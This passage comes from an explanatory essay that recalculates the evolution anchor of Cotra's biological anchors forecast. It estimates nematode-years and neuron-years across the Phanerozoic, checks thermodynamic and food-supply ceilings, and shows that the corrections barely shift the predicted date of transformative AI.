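This is 0.6% of the Phanerozoic. Heat and the loss of peat probably reduced animal numbers more than plant growth alone would suggest, but doubling the figure would only raise it to 1.2%.

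### The end of the Cretaceous

The asteroid that struck Mexico 66 million years ago darkened the sky and stopped much of the world's photosynthesis, possibly for a year or more. Floating algae and the animals that eat them store little energy, and plankton with chalky shells lost around nine-tenths of their species.

The change in fish numbers differed from ocean to ocean. In 2014, Elizabeth Sibert and colleagues measured how fast tiny fish teeth and shark scales had built up in deep-sea mud. Fish teeth are one of the few fossils that can show roughly how many individuals there were. In the Tethys, an ancient sea between Africa and Eurasia, the rate fell abruptly and stayed low for at least 3 million years. In the Pacific, it stayed at or above its earlier level for at least 4 million years, although many species of plankton there had died out.

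Life on the deep seabed also fared fairly well. Most species of foraminifera (single-celled organisms with shells) there survived, which would be hard to explain if hardly any food had reached them. Even in the crater, burrowing animals had returned within years, and a productive community lived there within about 30,000 years. Less carbon sank for about 3 million years. If this halved the food reaching the deep seabed, the mass of meiofauna there would have fallen by about a quarter during that time, lowering the Phanerozoic average by less than 0.2%.

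Dead matter in the soil gave soil animals a food reserve that plankton lacked. It can last for a decade or more, about as long as plant growth may have needed to recover, and the dead forests would have added a great deal of fresh litter. Nematodes, mites and springtails that eat bacteria, fungi or dead plants could have lived on this reserve through the darkness, although cold and fire must have killed many of them.

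Fossil leaves suggest that insects fared worse. In western North America, many specialised kinds of leaf damage disappeared at the boundary, and the usual variety took about 9 million years to return, although leaves at one site in Montana already had an unusually wide variety of damage less than 2 million years after the impact. In Patagonia, the usual variety returned in about 4 million years. Leaf damage shows how many ways insects fed on leaves, but not how many insects there were.

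### Did insects ever have a mass extinction?

Researchers disagree more about how insects fared at the end of the Permian than at the end of the Cretaceous. In 1993 Conrad Labandeira and Jack Sepkoski counted fossil families and concluded that the late Permian was a severe crisis in which several orders of insects vanished. In 2021 Labandeira and Sandra Schachat argued that mostly some groups replaced others, with little net loss of families or orders, and that insects have never had a true mass extinction. Corentin Jouault and colleagues disagreed in 2022. They analyzed fossil insects statistically and found three separate extinctions between the middle Permian and the Late Triassic, one of them at the Permian-Triassic boundary.

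Much of the disagreement comes from the poor fossil record. A group whose last known fossil dates from 5 million years before the boundary could have died out then or survived until the catastrophe without leaving later fossils that we know of. Neither side can determine how many individuals there were, and Schachat and Labandeira wrote that insect abundance is essentially impossible to measure from fossils.

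The dispute hardly affects the average number of neurons since the Cambrian, because insects and the other larger land arthropods have only about 8% of all neurons. If they had all vanished for 10 million years, the average would have fallen by about 0.15% of today's total. A crash in soil mites and springtails would change the number of animals more, but their fossils are too scarce to show whether one happened.

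### Smaller survivors

Fossil animals in the rocks just above an extinction are often unusually small, a pattern palaeontologists call the Lilliput effect. It can mean that large species died out, survivors grew less or newly evolved species were small. Snails seemed to be a clear example after the end-Permian extinction until researchers found much larger ones from the Early Triassic. Researchers still disagree about how general the shrinking was.

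If the effect extended to worms, it would have raised their number. According to the energy budget for soil nematodes, the same food supports about 1.75 times as many worms if each is half as heavy. Even if the food supply had also halved, the number of worms would have fallen by only 12%.

There is little reason to think that worms shrank, though. Vanreusel and colleagues report that nematodes at seeps and vents are often longer than those in the ordinary mud nearby. At one seep off West Africa, their dry weight was 0.32 to 0.94 micrograms, compared with 0.03 to 0.18 in the surrounding seabed. A longer worm may be better at moving between food and oxygen. In a low-oxygen sea, nematodes could have become larger while snails became smaller, and the same food would then have supported fewer nematodes.

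### The most that extinctions could have done

It is possible to limit the effect of all five mass extinctions without knowing how many animals survived any of them. Suppose that each one removed every animal on Earth for 10 million years, after which the numbers returned at once to normal:

(5 × 10) ÷ 540 ≈ 0.09

The average over 540 million years would fall by about 9%. The real fall must have been much smaller, because nematodes, arthropods and fish all survived every extinction since they evolved. If each event instead halved the number of animals for 5 million years, the average would fall by 2.3%. Calculations for the end-Permian and end-Cretaceous extinctions suggest that even this is too high.

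Halving the number of animals for 100 million years would lower the average by 9%, as much as five complete exterminations would. Low oxygen did persist on that timescale in the deep sea, where it could have lowered the average number of animals on the seabed by up to a quarter. On land, where most nematodes live, there is no sign of a comparable shortage of animals since soils formed.

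## What total does the population history give, and how far does it move the 10^41 estimate?

Cotra assumed a constant population of 10^21 nematodes over 600 million years, which comes to 6 × 10^29 nematode-years. We can recalculate this total with a population that varies over time, using estimates of how many nematodes live today, when they reached each habitat, and how climate and oxygen changed their numbers.

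### The sum in nematode-years

Most of the total comes from soil. The best guesses are that 1.1 × 10^21 nematodes live there now, that soil animals became widespread 400 million years ago, and that their average number since then was about 70% of today's:

1.1 × 10^21 × 0.7 × 400 million years ≈ 3.1 × 10^29 nematode-years

For the seabed, changes in climate and food suggest an average of about 80% of today's number. Leaving the sea below 3,000 m empty until 380 million years ago lowers that by another 18%, to about 66%. The thin layer of mixed mud in the early Paleozoic brings it down to roughly 60%:

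1.6 × 10^20 × 0.6 × 540 million years ≈ 5.2 × 10^28 nematode-years

Together these come to 3.6 × 10^29 nematode-years.

The low and high cases below use the ends of the earlier ranges for today's counts and for the date when soils filled with animals. Average populations over time need narrower ranges than the extremes estimated for soil, 0.35 and 1.5 times today's number, because those extremes describe moments when several changes coincided. The ranges for the averages, 0.5 to 1 times today's number for soil and 0.4 to 1 times for the seabed, are judgements.

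| | Low | Best guess | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soil nematodes today | 3 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^21 |
| Average since soils filled, as a share of today | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Years with soil animals | 330 million | 400 million | 470 million |
| **Nematode-years in soil** | 5.0 × 10^28 | 3.1 × 10^29 | 1.4 × 10^30 |
| Seabed nematodes today | 6 × 10^19 | 1.6 × 10^20 | 4 × 10^20 |
| Average since the Cambrian began, as a share of today | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
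| **Nematode-years in the seabed** | 1.3 × 10^28 | 5.2 × 10^28 | 2.2 × 10^29 |
| **Total nematode-years** | 6.2 × 10^28 | 3.6 × 10^29 | 1.6 × 10^30 |
| Average number alive over 540 million years | 1.2 × 10^20 | 6.7 × 10^20 | 3.0 × 10^21 |

The sum leaves out a few small items. Worms in microbial crusts on land before there were soils would add 2% at most, and the mass extinctions would subtract about as much. The 60 million years before the Cambrian would add less than 3%, even if the seabed had held as many animals then as it does now.

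The low and high totals differ by a factor of 26, mostly because of the tenfold range in today's soil count. Both are calculated as if every input were wrong in the same direction. If the errors in the soil estimate are independent, the likely error is a factor of about three and a half in either direction.

A cruder sum gives a similar answer. Suppose soils had 5 × 10^20 nematodes for 400 million years and the sea had between 10^20 and 10^21 for 540 million years. The soil figure is close to the 2019 census, without any correction for missed worms. If both populations averaged half those numbers, the total is 1.3 to 3.7 × 10^29 nematode-years. The upper end assumes more than twice as many marine worms as the high estimate from seabed cores, so it is probably too high for the sea and too low for the soil.

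### Why the answer is still about 10^41 FLOP

A year has 3.16 × 10^7 seconds. At Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s, one nematode-year is therefore 3.16 × 10^11 FLOP, and the three totals become:

Low: 6.2 × 10^28 × 3.16 × 10^11 ≈ 2 × 10^40 FLOP

Best guess: 3.6 × 10^29 × 3.16 × 10^11 ≈ 1.1 × 10^41 FLOP

High: 1.6 × 10^30 × 3.16 × 10^11 ≈ 5 × 10^41 FLOP

The cruder sum comes to between 4 × 10^40 and 1.2 × 10^41 FLOP.

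The best guess matches Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP almost exactly, but only because two changes nearly cancel. Cotra rounded 600 million years down to 10^16 seconds. Using the unrounded 1.9 × 10^16 seconds raises the estimate for a constant population of 10^21 worms to 1.9 × 10^41 FLOP. The population history then lowers it by a factor of 1.7.

Those 10^16 seconds are only 317 million years, which would start the count in the middle of the Carboniferous. In the same passage, Cotra also refers to "~1 billion years of evolutionary history", which would give 3.2 × 10^41 FLOP in the formula. The choice between these three lengths of time changes the estimate about as much as everything known about ancient soils, climates and oxygen.

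### Adding arthropods and fish

The neuron count also includes the other animals. The table below multiplies each present-day total by a rough estimate of the group's average abundance over the past 540 million years, relative to today. Copepods or similar animals were probably common for 89% of that time, and their average falls below 89% if the sea's food supply tripled at a steady rate. The insect average allows for the absence of ants and termites before the Cretaceous, and the fish average allows for the possibility that few fish lived at the ocean's middle depths until 100 million years ago.

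| Group | Neurons today | Average as a share of today | Neuron-years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nematodes | 3.9 × 10^23 | 52% | 1.1 × 10^32 |
| Copepods and similar animals | 1.0 × 10^23 | 53% | 2.9 × 10^31 |
| Insects and other larger land arthropods | 5 × 10^22 | 35% | 9 × 10^30 |
| Mites and springtails | 2.4 × 10^22 | 59% | 8 × 10^30 |
| Fish | 3 × 10^22 | 37% | 6 × 10^30 |
| Total | 6 × 10^23 | | 1.6 × 10^32 |

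If every neuron performs 33 FLOP/s, as in Cotra's estimate for a nematode, the total is 1.7 × 10^41 FLOP. Including the other animals multiplies the nematodes' total by 1.5, the same factor as today, because nematodes, like the other animals, were scarcer in the past.

Ray also estimated a historical total of 1 to 7 × 10^32 neuron-years. The low end multiplies a present-day count of 2.3 × 10^23 neurons by the 470 million years since insects evolved. The high end assumes that the number of neurons has risen and fallen in proportion to the total mass of plants and animals since the Cambrian, which Ray took from a published model. That mass is weak evidence about animals because most of it is plants. The high end also implies an average of 1.3 × 10^24 neurons alive at any one time, which is above the present-day range in Ray's summary. At 33 FLOP/s per neuron, Ray's range is 1.1 to 7 × 10^41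 FLOP.

The total assumes 30 million neurons per fish. What We Owe the Future's *Vertebrate neuron counts* (2023) gives 19.9 million for an average fish weighing 5.7 g, which would reduce the total by only about 1%.

The computation per fish neuron matters far more. At the human rate of 12,000 FLOP/s per neuron, fish alone would account for:

6 × 10^30 neuron-years × 12,000 FLOP/s × 3.16 × 10^7 s ≈ 2.3 × 10^42 FLOP

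That is 20 times the nematodes' total.

The human figure is very uncertain, and better counts of worms or fish can't correct an error as large as it may contain. It comes from Joe Carlsmith's *Brain computation report* for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith gives a median of about 10^15 FLOP/s for running one particular type of brain model, and warns that this is not a unique equivalent of the brain. The estimates he considers range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

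### What sunlight allows

Another way to estimate the total is to start from energy instead of animals. Ege Erdil did this in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* and arrived at 10^45 FLOP. The method uses Landauer's principle, a result from physics about the least energy needed to erase one bit of information:

minimum energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year. At 3 K, close to the temperature of empty space, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-23 joules, so a year's sunlight would be enough to erase about 10^47 bits.

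Erdil then made several reductions, which Ahuja and Schmidt list in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Earth's surface is at about 300 K, which removes two orders of magnitude. One FLOP probably requires 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes two or three more. Real nervous systems use far more energy than the minimum (four to five orders), and most sunlight never powers anything that evolves (two to three). The reductions total 11 orders of magnitude and leave 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

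The smallest reductions throughout would give 10^46 FLOP, and the largest would give 10^43. Erdil wrote that 10^45 "seems sufficiently big to be safe", which is a fair description, but it is not a strict limit. A strict limit would include only the reductions for temperature and for erasures per FLOP. It would be 10^51 or 10^52 FLOP, which is high enough to allow almost any number of worms.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten it during a 2023 mentorship programme. They argued that a human gets more computation from a joule of energy than the average joule of sunlight produces, so applying human efficiency to all of that energy should overestimate the total. Measuring human efficiency by the energy the brain uses gave an upper bound of 6 × 10^40 FLOP, and measuring it by the food the whole body needs gave 2 × 10^40. Both are below Cotra's 10^41. Their best guesses are much lower, at 9 × 10^37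 and 2 × 10^37.

The premise is reasonable, but it does not lead to those numbers. According to *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, the spreadsheet that accompanies the draft, the total is the energy in the system divided by the energy cost of one FLOP. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so at 10^15 FLOP/s it performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Applied to all the sunlight of a billion years, that gives:

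4 × 10^24 J × 10^9 years × 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule = 2 × 10^47 FLOP

This is about three million times the published bound for the brain. The whole-body calculation, at around 100 watts, gives 4 × 10^46 FLOP, which exceeds the published bound by a similar factor. The published bounds must therefore include another large reduction, presumably for sunlight that never reaches a nervous system, but the draft's explanation of the method does not justify one. Without a justification, 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 are estimates rather than upper bounds, and they are no reason to reject a tally of 10^41.

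### A ceiling from the food supply

Animals can't run on sunlight, so the food that plants and algae produce gives a tighter limit. Marine algae add roughly 50 billion tonnes of carbon a year to the 60 billion from land plants. Burning a gram of carbon in food releases about 40,000 joules, which makes 4.4 × 10^21 joules a year. If animals had eaten all of it since the Cambrian began, and had used every joule for thinking at the efficiency of a human brain, the total would be:

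4.4 × 10^21 J × 5.4 × 10^8 years × 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule ≈ 1.2 × 10^44 FLOP

This is an upper bound if production averaged no more than today's and no animal's nervous system was more efficient than Cotra's estimate for the human brain. Real animals must fall far short of it, because bacteria and fungi consume much of the food and animals also use energy to move, grow and digest.

We can use the same arithmetic to check Cotra's figure of 10^4 FLOP/s for one worm. In the 2019 soil census, an average nematode respires about 0.25 micrograms of carbon a month, which is roughly 0.01 joules, or 4 × 10^-9 watts. At the efficiency of a human brain, that power would support 190,000 FLOP/s, so Cotra's figure would take about 5% of the worm's energy. A resting person's brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. On this evidence 10^4 FLOP/s is plausible, and the true figure could be at most about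 20 times higher unless a worm's neurons are more efficient than a person's.

### Is the neurons' total the right one?

Some critics accept the count of animals but doubt that it measures the computation evolution needed. Nuño Sempere pointed out in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* (2022) that neurons respond to their surroundings, so rerunning evolution on a computer would require simulating those surroundings too. Sempere could not say how detailed they would need to be. The video game Minecraft runs on about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, which is tiny compared with the 10^25 FLOP/s for nematodes, but simulating a whole planet in fine detail could take far more computation than simulating the animals.

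One commenter replied that 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s could go to the environment without changing the total much. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is nearly 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre. The reply holds if the computation needed for the environment depends on area. But if each worm needed 10^11 FLOP/s for its own detailed environment, the computation required would rise by seven orders of magnitude and would again be proportional to the number of worms. A soil nematode lives among grains, roots and bacteria that differ from one millimetre to the next, but human intelligence seems unlikely to have depended on those details.

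Erdil raised a separate worry, that Earth may have been lucky. Evolution may have run on a great many planets and produced intelligence on very few, and anyone able to ask how much computation it took would live on one of those few. Earth's total would then underestimate the computation evolution normally needs to produce intelligence.

In a comment, Erdil quantified this using a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which intelligence requires several "hard steps", each unlikely to happen within a planet's lifetime. With N steps, the chance of completing them all grows with the Nth power of the time available. If the chance on a given planet was about 10^-20, reaching roughly even odds takes 10^(20/N) times as long. That is 100 times as long for ten hard steps and nearly 5 million times as long for three.

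The correction could also be zero. Hanson's model implies that hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart on average, but humans diverged from other apes over only a few million years. If general intelligence depends mainly on what happened in that short time, luck in the earlier steps doesn't matter to AI developers. The range of possible corrections is far wider than the range for nematode-years.

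There are also reasons to lower the total. Cotra noted that the size of a population depends on the food and space in its niche, and nothing adjusted that size to evolve intelligence efficiently. Natural selection is also noisy, since an intelligent animal can still die in a flood. Someone who wanted to evolve intelligence could use far fewer animals and test them more fairly, and would have little reason to include 10^21 soil worms.

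### What the correction does to the forecast

Cotra gave 10% of the weight to the evolution anchor, 80% to the five anchors with lower compute estimates, and 10% to the possibility that even the evolution anchor would not be enough.

The best guess from the population history moves the centre of the evolution anchor's distribution by about 0.05 orders of magnitude from the rounded 10^41, or 0.2 from the unrounded figure. The low and high cases move it by 0.7 orders of magnitude in either direction, about a seventh of the distribution's standard deviation of five orders. Assuming that fish neurons compute at the human rate moves it by only 1.4 orders.

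How far these shifts move the date of reaching the requirement depends on how fast "effective compute" grows. Effective compute is the computation available for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. A fivefold larger requirement would be reached 15 months later at the expected rate and eight months later at the actual rate. These delays apply only to the evolution anchor, so with a tenth of the weight they would move the overall forecast by weeks. They would be longer if growth slowed, as it might well do before anyone could afford 10^41 FLOP.

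Alexander also found that the forecast barely changes if every anchor is removed except the one for a human-sized brain trained on tasks lasting hours to days. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and the remaining one is near the average of them all. A commenter on Sempere's post similarly said that raising the evolution anchor by six orders of magnitude would change Cotra's result only slightly. The increase would matter more to someone who relied on the anchor as an upper bound, as Sempere did.

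The estimate of algorithmic progress, by contrast, affected every anchor. Cotra had based it mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. That is an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built yet. Later research showed that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, such as advancing the frontier, than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 system had become an easy task. Over six years, the gap between Cotra's 30% a year and the actual 200% compounds:

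(3.0 ÷ 1.3)^6 ≈ 150

A 150-fold error is about 30 times as large as the difference between the best guess for nematodes and either extreme. When John Crox put the observed growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, the predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.
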